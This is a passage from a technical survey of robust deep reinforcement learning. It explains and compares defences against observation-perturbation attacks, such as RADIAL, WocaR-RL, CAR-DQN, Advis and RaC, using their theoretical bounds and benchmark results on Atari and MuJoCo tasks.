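SA-DQN has a similar penalty but uses a fixed margin. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that if the true values of two actions differ by less than this margin, the network can satisfy the penalty only by distorting its estimates. In one Freeway episode they examined, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values. A margin proportional to the difference avoids this problem, but performance depends heavily on the proportion. On RoadRunner, the unattacked score was 44,495 with a margin of half the difference, 20,385 with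 a quarter and 4,870 with three quarters. Oikarinen and colleagues chose one half for simplicity and did not tune it, so another game might need a different value.

### RADIAL for PPO

A policy with continuous actions has no separate output for each action, so there are no ranges to compare. RADIAL-PPO therefore bounds the ordinary loss. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the action's new probability with the worst one that the output limits allow:

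L_adv = − average of min( ρ_wc A, clip(ρ_wc, 0.8, 1.2) A )

In RADIAL, the ratio ρ_wc uses the lowest possible probability of an action if its advantage A is positive and the highest possible if A is negative. This represents an attack that makes good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible.

The small network that illustrated interval bounds for SA-Reg had a mean action of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bounds allowed the mean to move between −0.2 and 0.5. Suppose the agent took the action 0.4. If this was a good action, RADIAL puts the mean at −0.2, as far from 0.4 as the bounds allow, and the action's probability density falls to 53% of its unattacked value. If it was a bad action, RADIAL puts the mean at 0.4, and the density rises by 8%. An attack can't actually push the mean below 0, where the density would still be 79% of its unattacked value,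 so loose bounds make the loss too pessimistic.

An action with an advantage of zero adds nothing to this loss, however much an attack changes its probability. This is the main difference from SA-Reg, which would still penalise the change. Andam and colleagues note that RADIAL's released code uses a different formula, which takes the minimum over the lowest, highest and current probabilities. The two formulas should give the same result, because PPO's clipped term only moves in one direction as the probability rises.

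### How RADIAL performed

Oikarinen and colleagues took ordinary DQN agents for four Atari games and trained them further with a budget of 1/255. Ten-step PGD at that budget had almost no effect on their scores. At 3/255, the RoadRunner agent still scored 39,560, about twice SA-DQN's score. Training took 17 hours in total, against 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. It was faster partly because it used plain interval bounds. With those bounds, SA-DQN scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack.

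They also tested RADIAL-PPO on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates. The agents trained on 200 levels, and the test included levels they had not seen:

| Game | Levels | PPO, no attack | PPO, 5/255 | RADIAL-PPO, no attack | RADIAL-PPO, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Training | 30.20 | 8.79 | 28.03 | 27.50 |
| | All | 26.09 | 8.51 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | Training | 8.31 | 3.32 | 7.12 | 7.34 |
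| | All | 6.65 | 3.36 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | Training | 8.69 | 3.42 | 6.59 | 6.83 |
| | All | 4.22 | 3.15 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

The robustness carried over to new levels. RADIAL lowered the nominal score on the training levels of all three games, but on the full set of levels it made no difference to the score in FruitBot and CoinRun. In those two games, part of the drop on the training levels probably came from losing memorised detail that would not have helped on other levels.

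The results on simulated robots are less informative because they rely on MAD, which can do barely more damage than random noise. With a budget of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO kept a return of 4,475 on Walker2d, compared with 3,264 for SA-PPO. On Hopper the two were about equal, and on HalfCheetah an ordinary PPO agent did better than both. Another attack that used a learned model of the robot to push its predicted path off course over three steps was about as strong as MAD.

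### WocaR-RL: learning a worst-case value

RADIAL estimates advantages from ordinary episodes, so they include the long-term effect of a mistake only if the agent acts normally afterwards. A real adversary can attack again at the next step, when the agent is already in a worse position. WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead estimates the return under an attack that continues at every step.

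It begins with the set of actions that an adversary could make the policy take in a given state:

A_adv(s) = { a : π(ŝ) = a for some ŝ in B(s) }

An extra network then learns a worst-case action value by assuming that the adversary will always choose the worst action in this set:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ min Q_wc(s′, a′) ], over all a′ in A_adv(s′)

For example, suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can induce two actions in the next state, with worst-case values of 10 and 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the agent were certain to take the better action, the target would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A third action worth −50 would not change the target if no allowed perturbation could induce it.

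The lower value then spreads backwards. If an earlier step also has a reward of 1 and always leads to this one, its target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14 instead of 10. The network can therefore learn lower values for dangerous states several steps before anything goes wrong.

For a deterministic policy, this is the same calculation as finding the worst adversary in an SA-MDP, except that it searches over actions instead of observations. This makes the search much smaller for a robot like Ant, which has 111 inputs but only eight action components. PA-AD also takes advantage of this difference.

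In practice the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Convex relaxation may include actions that no perturbation can induce, which makes the value too low. For continuous actions, the minimum comes from 50 steps of PGD, which may miss the worst action and leave the value too high. The network's training data may also contain few examples of the actions that matter most, since an unattacked agent rarely takes them.

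### How WocaR-RL uses the worst-case value

In the PPO version, the policy's loss uses A + κ₁Q_wc in place of the advantage A, so the policy becomes more likely to choose actions that remain good under attack. A larger weight κ₁ makes the agent more cautious. In the earlier example, the bridge is worth 100 normally and 40 in the worst case, so it scores 100 + 40κ₁. The detour is worth 90 and 60, so it scores 90 + 60κ₁. The agent should therefore prefer the detour once κ₁ exceeds 0.5.

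WocaR-RL also includes an SA-Reg penalty, weighted by the importance of each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q_wc(s, a), over all actions a

In Pong, when the ball is far away, the state might be worth 10 and the worst action 9.8, giving a weight of 0.2. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action might be worth −1, and the weight rises to 11. SA-Reg alone would weight both states equally.

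However, Andam and colleagues found that the released code leaves out these weights. It also computes the reachable actions for a perturbation of 0.01 in every task, although the usual test budget is 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. The agent is thus trained for a much weaker adversary than the one it faces in testing, so results from this code are weak evidence of how well the full method works.

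### Minimising the largest error

Li and colleagues propose a different worst case, the largest error, which they minimise instead of the average because they blame the fragility of trained agents on rare large errors. They call the largest error the infinity error, after the mathematical norm that measures a function by its largest value. They published a version for DQN in 2024 and extended the method to PPO in February 2025.

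Because Q* is unknown during training, we can't measure its distance from Q directly, but we can bound it using the Bellman error, which is the measurable difference between a Q-value and its target. If the Bellman error is at most e everywhere, Q differs from Q* by at most e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a maximum Bellman error of 0.01 guarantees that no Q-value is wrong by more than 1. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee, since in some tasks the average can be tiny while the largest error in Q is not.

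Their DQN loss, CAR-DQN, looks for the largest error over all states, actions and allowed observations:

max over s and a, of d(s, a) · max over ŝ in B(s), of | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

Here d(s, a) measures how often the agent takes action a in state s. The target comes from the true state s, although strictly it should come from ŝ. Using ŝ would require knowing what would have happened if ŝ had been the true state, which an ordinary episode doesn't reveal. In a smooth environment, the resulting discrepancy is at most proportional to ε. Li and colleagues warn that once the training loss falls below this discrepancy, reducing the loss further may increase the error they want to minimise.

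Updating only on the single worst step would waste the rest of the batch, so CAR-DQN uses a weighted sum. If eᵢ is the largest error for step i over its perturbation set, the weight of that step is

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(eⱼ/λ)

L2C2-v2 emphasises its worst states in the same way, but sets the scale from the batch's average penalty instead of using a fixed λ. As λ decreases, the loss moves from the average towards the true maximum. That maximum is the largest error in a batch of only 32 recorded steps, and may be far below the largest error in the whole task.

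For the action taken, CAR-DQN penalises almost the same quantity as the version of RADIAL that failed on Pong and Freeway. The two main differences are that CAR-DQN gives more weight to the worst steps and doesn't restrict the values of actions the agent did not take. Either difference could explain why CAR-DQN worked so much better on those games.

CAR-PPO takes the lowest value of PPO's clipped objective within the perturbation set, as RADIAL-PPO tries to do, and gives more weight to the samples with the highest loss. This weighting seems less well suited to PPO because, even without an attack, an action with a negative advantage has a higher loss than one with a positive advantage. At λ = 1, ignoring PPO's entropy bonus, a sample with an advantage of −2 gets about 55 times the weight of one with +2. The agent may therefore focus on avoiding bad actions even in states where its policy is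 already stable.

### Results on Atari

Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents, and with a version of WocaR-DQN that they trained themselves. All four methods started from the same ordinary agent and trained with a budget of 1/255. The table shows the scores under ten-step PGD for the versions that use convex relaxation:

| Game | Budget | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
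|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 30.0 | 33.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| | 1/255 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| | 5/255 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | None | 1,236 | 1,342 | 1,315 | 1,350 |
| | 1/255 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,348 |
| | 5/255 | 1,030 | 1,093 | 1,094 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | None | 46,372 | 46,224 | 43,686 | 49,398 |
| | 1/255 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 49,456 |
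| | 5/255 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

Under attacks at the training budget, no method lost more than about 3% of its score, so the methods differ mainly in how well they play without an attack. CAR-DQN did best on BankHeist and RoadRunner and roughly matched RADIAL on Freeway. These results fit the theory that robustness need not reduce nominal return, at least for perturbations of one grey level. At 5/255, RADIAL did clearly better than CAR-DQN on RoadRunner, but no agent had trained for that budget.

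CAR-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN was much larger when both used PGD instead of convex relaxation to find the worst observation. On RoadRunner at 1/255, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 and SA-DQN scored 20,482. At 3/255, CAR-DQN scored 25,740 and SA-DQN scored 0. This is good evidence that CAR-DQN's loss depends less on having a guaranteed bound.

WocaR-DQN did no better than RADIAL on most of these tests, although only WocaR-DQN accounts for repeated attacks. If the main problem on Atari is a fragile network, a loss that makes each decision more stable may be enough. Worst-case values should help more on tasks where the agent needs to avoid dangerous states.

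### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham introduced adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) in 2025. It penalises the return that the agent loses because it is mistaken about the true state. For example, a car may estimate that it is in the middle of the road when it is close to a wall. The error is the return it would have earned with a correct reading minus the return it earns with the false one. If the road is wide and both readings lead to equally good driving, the error is close to zero, even if the car steers differently.

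SA-Reg only bounds this difference through changes in the policy's output, whereas ACoE tries to estimate it. According to Andam and colleagues, this requires two extra networks, one to estimate the counterfactual error and another to predict the reward for taking an action in a neighbouring state. The second is needed because an ordinary episode contains only the reward for the true state. Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of their comparison because it did not converge within the 2 million steps they allowed each method. It may need longer training, since the two extra networks have to become accurate before their estimates are of much use.

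### Advis: estimating the attacked return from ordinary episodes

Advis, the reweighting method that Andam and colleagues published in September 2026, also estimates the return under attack. Its technique is known as importance sampling, and each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several complete episodes without an attack.
2. Compute limits on the policy's output, and use RADIAL's rule to find the worst-case probability of each action taken.
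3. Divide that probability by the action's probability when the agent took it, and multiply these ratios along the episode.
4. Use the products as weights to estimate the average return under attack.
5. Update the policy with the ordinary PPO loss plus a loss based on this estimate.

After step t, the weight of an episode is

wₜ = Π π_wc(aₖ|sₖ) / π_old(aₖ|sₖ), for k = 0 to t

and the simplest estimate of the attacked return is the average of w × R over all episodes, where w is the weight after the last step and R is the return.

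Because the ratios multiply, small differences can become enormous. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight is 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100.

The weights can also become unreliable when the ratios average exactly 1. Suppose each ratio is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but the variance after n steps is 1.01ⁿ − 1. This is 1.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000, a common length for a MuJoCo episode. After 1,000 steps, a typical weight is only 0.007, and a few episodes with huge weights make up most of the average. If the true value were 1, an estimate from 100 such episodes would have a standard error of about 14.

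### Controlling the variance

Andam and colleagues reduce the variance in two main ways. They weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't change a reward the agent has already received. They also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. Suppose two episodes have returns of 100 and 50 and weights of 0.02 and 0.08. The simple estimate is (0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 50) / 2 = 3, which is far below either return. Dividing by the sum gives (2 + 4) / 0.1 = 60. This second estimate has some bias, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows. In their tests, dividing by the sum generally made agents more robust, and combining both changes gave the lowest variance.

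Advis's short windows also limit the variance, but an estimate from one window can miss harm that appears only after the window ends. Advis can carry the weight over to the next window, but this brings back some of the variance.

Advis can use the estimated attacked return in its loss in three ways: by maximising it, by minimising its squared difference from the nominal return, or by penalising it only when it is lower than the nominal return. None of the three was best on every task, but Advis kept a higher return under its most damaging attack than five other robust methods on each of three MuJoCo tasks.

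Advis does not estimate the return under the true worst adversary, because RADIAL's rule chooses the worst probability for each action separately, and there may be no single perturbation that produces them all. For example, if good actions lie on both sides of the policy's mean, the rule moves the mean left for some and right for others. It also uses ordinary advantages to decide which actions are good. So although Advis accounts for how repeated attacks accumulate, it does not plan an attack several steps ahead as SA-RL does.

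### Bounds on the lost return

In another paper from September 2026, Andam and colleagues derive related bounds for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, although these methods seem to rest on different ideas. Let G be the return lost to the worst attack, and let D be the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without that attack, averaged over the states the policy visits when it is not attacked. The corrected SA-Reg bound is G ≤ αD, where α = 2 max|R| / (1−γ)².

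For RADIAL, they prove that

G ≤ − E[ A(s, a) ] / (1−γ) + α_A D, with α_A = 2γ max|A| / (1−γ)²

The expectation is over states from unattacked episodes and actions from the attacked policy. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, RADIAL minimises the first term. This term would equal the lost return exactly if attacks changed the agent's actions but not the states it visited. Since attacks do change the states, the bound needs another term, which is the SA-Reg penalty with a different constant.

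This bound can be tighter than SA-Reg's when individual mistakes reduce the expected return only slightly. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the attack changes the agent's action 1% of the time in every state. If no advantage exceeds 0.5 in size and each mistake reduces the expected return by 0.5, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 99, for a total of 99.5. This is about half of SA-Reg's bound of 200. If a single mistake could reduce the expected return by 50, RADIAL's bound would be 100 times larger, which is too large to guarantee anything.

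The bound for WocaR-RL is

G ≤ − E[ A_wc(s, a) ] / (1−γ) + 2αD

where A_wc is the advantage when the agent remains under attack afterwards, and the actions come from the unattacked policy. Andam and colleagues present this as a reason to combine WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. But by a standard identity that they use elsewhere in the paper, E[ A_wc(s, a) ] / (1−γ) is exactly G. The bound therefore reads G ≤ −G + 2αD, which simplifies to G ≤ αD. This is just the SA-Reg bound again.

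The rearrangement suggests why WocaR-RL needs SA-Reg. The WocaR-RL term shrinks as the lost return grows, so minimising it alone does not ensure that the nominal and attacked returns stay close. In the experiments, adding SA-Reg improved the attacked returns of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on all three tasks. The RADIAL bound offers a reasonable explanation for RADIAL's improvement, although both bounds are usually too loose to predict the size of the effect.

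### Learning the penalty weight

RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of SA-Reg during training, belongs to a family of methods that treat robustness as a constraint (RaC). Andam and colleagues maximise the nominal return, provided that the return under attack stays above some limit. The standard method for such problems adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier. For a limit on the lost return, this gives

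max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ( C(π) − Δ )

Here J is the nominal return. As before, C is the bound on the lost return and Δ is the tolerated loss. The multiplier λ plays the same role as the penalty weight, so existing methods correspond to solving this problem with a fixed λ.

RaC-SA uses the SA-Reg bound for C. RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound, so its penalty contains both the RADIAL term and the SA-Reg term.

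RaC-Mono has a different constraint, which requires that the attacked return not fall from one update to the next. To check this, it uses a lower bound on the improvement:

C(π) = E[ A_wc(s, a) ] / (1−γ) − α_wc D

The worst-case advantage here is that of the previous policy, while the actions come from the new one. The constant α_wc has the same form as α, with the largest worst-case advantage in place of the largest reward. If C is at least zero, the update should not reduce the attacked return by more than an error that depends on how far the policy moved. This result justifies WocaR-RL's objective better than the bound on G does, because it concerns the attacked return and does not follow from the SA-Reg bound.

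The constants in these bounds are so large that they would normally overwhelm the ordinary objective. The RaC methods therefore rescale the constraint's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient, then multiply it by λ. In RaC-SA, this removes the constant from the policy update, so the constant affects only how λ changes. In RaC-Radial, the constant still determines the balance between the SA-Reg and RADIAL terms. With the figures from the example above, the SA-Reg term is about 200 times as large as the RADIAL term, so RaC-Radial may behave more like SA-Reg than its name suggests.

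Learning the multiplier λ still requires tuning. Andam and colleagues searched over its learning rate and its maximum value, trying 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the maximum. Because the bounds are so loose, the constraint may appear to be violated throughout training even if the agent is quite robust. In that case λ would rise to its maximum and stay there, and RaC would act as an ordinary penalty that phases in during training. The gradual start could still be useful, because the RaC methods train with the full attack budget from the beginning, while SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL raise it slowly.

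## The two families tested against the same attacks

Researchers usually choose and tune the attacks that they test their own defence with, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Two papers that Andam and colleagues published in September 2026 come closest to a common test. The first introduces Advis and compares it with methods from both families, while the second introduces the RaC methods and covers only robust learning. Both run the same large collection of attacks on every agent.

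### How the comparison worked

The tasks were HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with the usual attack budgets of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05. Every agent trained with PPO for 2 million steps and had a policy network with two layers of 64 units. In the first paper, Andam and colleagues also removed the extras that earlier authors had added to their methods. Only the SA-Reg agents trained with the SA-Reg penalty, and the ATLA agents had no memory. (The paper calls ATLA "SA-ATLA", although it doesn't include SA-Reg.)

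They then trained 2,328 attackers against each method's agent: 432 using Robust Sarsa, 600 using SA-RL and 1,296 using PA-AD. Each attacker was one combination of training settings run with one random seed. For Robust Sarsa, they tried six learning rates, six weights for the penalty on the critic and four speeds for updating its target network, and ran each of the 144 combinations with three random seeds.

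Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. The score is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. An agent's worst attacked return is its lowest score against any of the 2,328 attackers.

### Results for the separate methods

| Task | Return | SA-Reg | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Nominal | 4,903 | 4,054 | 5,666 | 5,401 | 4,294 | 4,781 |
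| | Worst attack | 3,796 | 4,028 | −89 | 343 | 1,934 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | Nominal | 3,555 | 3,487 | 3,317 | 3,261 | 3,106 | 2,600 |
| | Worst attack | 1,129 | 859 | 596 | 869 | 615 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | Nominal | 6,129 | 3,114 | 6,403 | 6,132 | 5,781 | 4,627 |
| | Worst attack | 401 | 543 | 185 | 222 | 1,624 | 2,155 |

Advis, the paper's own method, did best under attack on all three tasks. Among the five older methods, neither family did best on every task. On HalfCheetah, SA-Reg and RADIAL kept about twice the return of PA-ATLA, the better of the two adversarial training methods. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept about three times as much as RADIAL and four times as much as SA-Reg. SA-Reg did best of the five on Hopper, but it still lost two thirds of its return.

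RADIAL lost less than 1% of its return on HalfCheetah but 75% on Hopper. One likely reason is that a HalfCheetah episode always runs to its full length, while Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. A wrong action may slow the HalfCheetah agent a little, but it can make the other two fall and lose all of their remaining reward. RADIAL and SA-Reg don't plan for repeated attacks, which should reduce their returns more on Hopper and Walker2d.

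The choice of attack also affected the ranking. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent scored 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, the kind of adversary it had trained against, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. Without Robust Sarsa, it would have ranked first on this task, ahead of Advis. Robust Sarsa was the most damaging attack in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and task, and SA-RL in seven. PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time but was the most damaging in only one, which is unsurprising on tasks with so few inputs.

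The interquartile mean can make a collapse look more complete than it is. SA-Reg's score of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097, which suggests that the agent still walked well in some episodes. For example, an agent that scored 6,000 in 17% of episodes and 400 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 400, a standard deviation of about 2,100 and an ordinary mean of about 1,350. The interquartile mean can also hide failures, since an agent that falls in a fifth of its episodes may score as well as one that never falls. Anyone deploying a robot would also want to know how often it falls.

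### Combining the methods

In the RaC paper, Andam and colleagues added SA-Reg to RADIAL and WocaR-RL and attacked the resulting agents in the same way. Each cell below gives the nominal return followed by the worst return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
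| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL raised its worst return from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. The method Liang and colleagues designed includes a weighted SA-Reg penalty, so the figures for WocaR-RL alone do not represent it well. They do show that learning worst-case values achieves little if the policy's outputs remain unstable.

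The gains on Walker2d are more surprising. SA-Reg alone kept 401 and RADIAL alone kept 543, but the two together kept 3,977. Adding SA-Reg also raised RADIAL's nominal return from 3,114 to 4,588. Perhaps each penalty corrects a weakness that the other doesn't, but the agents trained with a single penalty may also have been poorly tuned. RaC-SA supports the second explanation, since it kept 3,866 using only the SA-Reg measure with a weight that changed during training.

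Both papers report identical scores for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first. It does allow a comparison between Advis and combined methods, which neither paper makes. Advis kept scores of 4,111 on HalfCheetah and 2,155 on Walker2d, and both combinations with SA-Reg beat it on both tasks. Its lead in the first paper is therefore over methods used alone. Advis remains ahead on Hopper, where RaC-Radial comes close with 1,487. Neither paper tests Advis combined with SA-Reg.

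In the second paper, a RaC method scored highest on each task, but no single RaC method was reliably best. RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono fell far short of WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on Walker2d. Results also depended on the tolerated loss of return, and 20% was the most consistent of the three values tested. A stricter tolerance can evidently produce a less robust agent. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with 10%.

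### How these scores compare with earlier ones

The next table compares the lowest returns under attack from the September papers with those from earlier tests. Each group used its own attackers. The ATLA agents have no memory and no SA-Reg penalty. The last column shows WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, which is closer to the original design.

| Method | Task | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
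|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with SA-Reg | HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 1,443 | 2,839 | 3,796 |
| | Hopper | 1,076 | 1,286 | 1,528 | 1,129 |
| | Walker2d | 2,908 | 997 | 281 | 401 |
| RADIAL | HalfCheetah | – | 1,327 | – | 4,028 |
| | Hopper | – | 993 | – | 859 |
| | Walker2d | – | 426 | – | 543 |
| WocaR-RL | HalfCheetah | – | 2,270 | – | 4,397 |
| | Hopper | – | 1,171 | – | 1,151 |
| | Walker2d | – | 1,064 | – | 4,444 |
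| ATLA | HalfCheetah | 2,170 | – | – | 343 |
| | Hopper | 976 | – | – | 869 |
| | Walker2d | 2,213 | – | – | 222 |

Scores fell most for SA-Reg on Walker2d and for ATLA on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Scores on Hopper have hardly changed, and on HalfCheetah SA-Reg scored higher in 2026 than in any earlier test. More attackers can only lower an agent's worst score, so the increases must come from differences in the agents or in the simulator. Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator. Scores also vary widely within each test. Li and colleagues measured WocaR-RL's worst result on Walker2d as 1,064, with a standard deviation of 999.

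### Attackers tuned for one defence

Where scores fell, one likely cause is that the earlier tests used weaker attackers. Andam and colleagues ran 432 PA-AD configurations against six defences and listed the strongest 5% against each, about 22 configurations. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of configurations on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlaps were low, so settings that break one defence often fail against another. A researcher who tunes an attack on ordinary PPO and reuses it on a new defence may find the defence robust only because the attack is poorly tuned for it.

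Earlier papers used far fewer attackers, in some cases only 30 or 50. Zhang and colleagues were unusually thorough for 2021, using more than a hundred per agent, but they chose the SA-RL adversaries' learning rates differently for each defence. Against ATLA agents, these ranged from about a third to three times the rates of the adversary the agent had trained with, so the agent may have faced opponents much like that one. Andam and colleagues used the same wide grid for every defence, which may partly explain why ATLA did so much worse in their tests.

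The algorithm that trains the attacker can matter more than its settings. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with both PPO and SAC. On Walker2d, a PPO agent with the SA-Reg penalty scored 4,101 against the attacker trained with PPO and 293 against the one trained with SAC. The order was reversed on Hopper, where the agent scored 1,528 against the PPO attacker and 3,686 against the SAC attacker. Andam and colleagues trained all their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with PPO. Their 2,328 attackers cover many settings but few learning algorithms, and an attacker trained with SAC might lower some of the reported scores further.

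### Averages, minimums and tail measures

A good average return across attackers can hide severe failures against some of them. Andam and colleagues tested each of five agents against 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent with the best mean and median returns failed catastrophically against some attacks, while another agent with a lower average had no such failures.

The minimum return reveals these failures but depends on a single attacker. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) offers a compromise. Financial analysts use it to average over the worst possible losses, and Andam and colleagues use it to average over the worst attackers:

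CVaR_α = the average return against the most damaging fraction α of attackers

With 2,328 attackers and α = 0.01, this is the average over the 23 or so that do the most damage. Suppose agent A keeps 4,000 against 99 of 100 attackers but nothing against the last one, while agent B keeps 3,000 against all of them:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,960 | 3,000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 (worst five) | 3,200 | 3,000 |
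| CVaR at α = 0.02 (worst two) | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3,000 |

A similar reversal happened on Walker2d. Advis did better than SA-Reg at α up to 0.02, but SA-Reg did better from 0.02 to 0.1, the largest value plotted. Most attackers evidently did less damage to SA-Reg than its minimum of 401 suggests. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, Advis led throughout, from 0.01 to 0.1.

Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable. But the researchers chose the grid of attackers, so CVaR isn't the probability-weighted risk that its name suggests. Adding a hundred useless attack configurations to the grid would raise every agent's CVaR without making any agent safer. A determined attacker who can run many attacks and keep the best one will get close to the minimum, so the minimum is the better measure for that case. CVaR is more informative about attackers who have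 limited opportunity to tune their attacks.

### Inherited coding errors

Andam and colleagues found an error in the original SA-Reg code that had spread because many research groups built their code on that of earlier papers. The error is in the noisy gradient search (SGLD) for the worst observation. The search should add noise of size √(2η/β), where η is the step size, but the code multiplied this noise by an extra factor of η.

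The effect is largest early in training, when the budget is small. On Hopper, at a tenth of the full budget and with ten search steps, η is 0.00075, so the noise is about 1,300 times too weak. The search therefore barely moves from its starting point and finds a penalty close to zero. When Andam and colleagues compared the methods during training, the search's estimates were far below the limits from convex relaxation. Power iteration, another search method, came closer to those limits in a single step.

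The error probably doesn't explain why some earlier scores were higher. It weakens the training of SA-Reg agents that use the search, which should make them less robust, and doesn't affect agents trained with convex relaxation. It could raise scores if the MAD attack used the same faulty search, but MAD was rarely the strongest attack in those papers. Andam and colleagues did not measure how much correcting the error changes an agent's score.

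### Training time and the cost of testing

They also timed every method on HalfCheetah:

| Method | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.18 |
| Advis | 0.87 |
| Advis, with batches of similar size to the others' | 1.67 |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 |
| RaC-SA | 2.50 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 2.53 |
| ATLA | 2.53 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 2.76 |
| RaC-Radial | 3.01 |
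| RaC-Mono | 3.21 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 |

Advis appears to train faster than ordinary PPO, even though PPO does strictly less work, because Advis used larger batches and ran five copies of the simulator in parallel, while the other methods ran two. The fairer figure for Advis is 1.67 hours, which is still the lowest training time of any robust method.

ATLA took only slightly longer than RADIAL, even though it trains a second agent, because RADIAL's convex relaxation takes time and ATLA doesn't need it. PA-ATLA was much slower because it computes a gradient attack for each observation, and collecting data alone took 2.83 hours. On a slower simulator, the adversary's extra episodes would add more time.

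Testing required far more computation than training. The full set of attacks took 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one task, or about 58 days on a single processor core. The eight methods in the RaC paper needed 33,168 CPU-hours in total. Trying a random selection of configurations instead may take less computation. When Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random configurations of Robust Sarsa on PA-ATLA agents, none beat the strongest attack from the full grid, but the larger samples came close.

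### Was the comparison fair?

Equal training steps may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues gave PPO and SA-PPO 2 million steps on these three tasks but ATLA 5 million, because agents that train against an adversary usually take longer to converge. Their checks partway through training, on ATLA agents with memory and the SA-Reg penalty, gave these returns under Robust Sarsa:

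| Task | After 2 million steps | After 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,986 | 4,806 |
| Hopper | 631 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d | 1,744 | 3,239 |

On Hopper, the agent's attacked return at 2 million steps was less than a third of its final value. A run planned for 2 million steps could probably do better than a longer run stopped at that point, so the table may overstate the handicap of shorter training. However, Andam and colleagues' pseudocode for ATLA counts the adversary's steps separately, so ATLA already used up to twice as many simulator steps as the robust learning methods. Matching the agent's own steps suits a fast simulator, but matching total steps would be more appropriate for training on a real robot and would put ATLA at a further disadvantage.

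Removing SA-Reg and memory was a reasonable way to isolate what each method contributes, but it left the strongest known form of adversarial training untested against these attackers. In the original experiments, these two additions more than doubled ATLA's attacked return on HalfCheetah and nearly doubled it on Hopper. The RaC paper restores SA-Reg to the robust learning methods but doesn't test ATLA or PA-ATLA. The high scores for combinations are therefore weak evidence of which family is better.

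RADIAL may also have had unsuitable settings. Oikarinen and colleagues gave the ordinary and adversarial losses equal weight for PPO. Andam and colleagues list weights between 0.001 and 0.1, which multiply the adversarial loss in their pseudocode. If they trained the agents this way, the adversarial loss had at most a tenth of its original weight relative to the ordinary loss.

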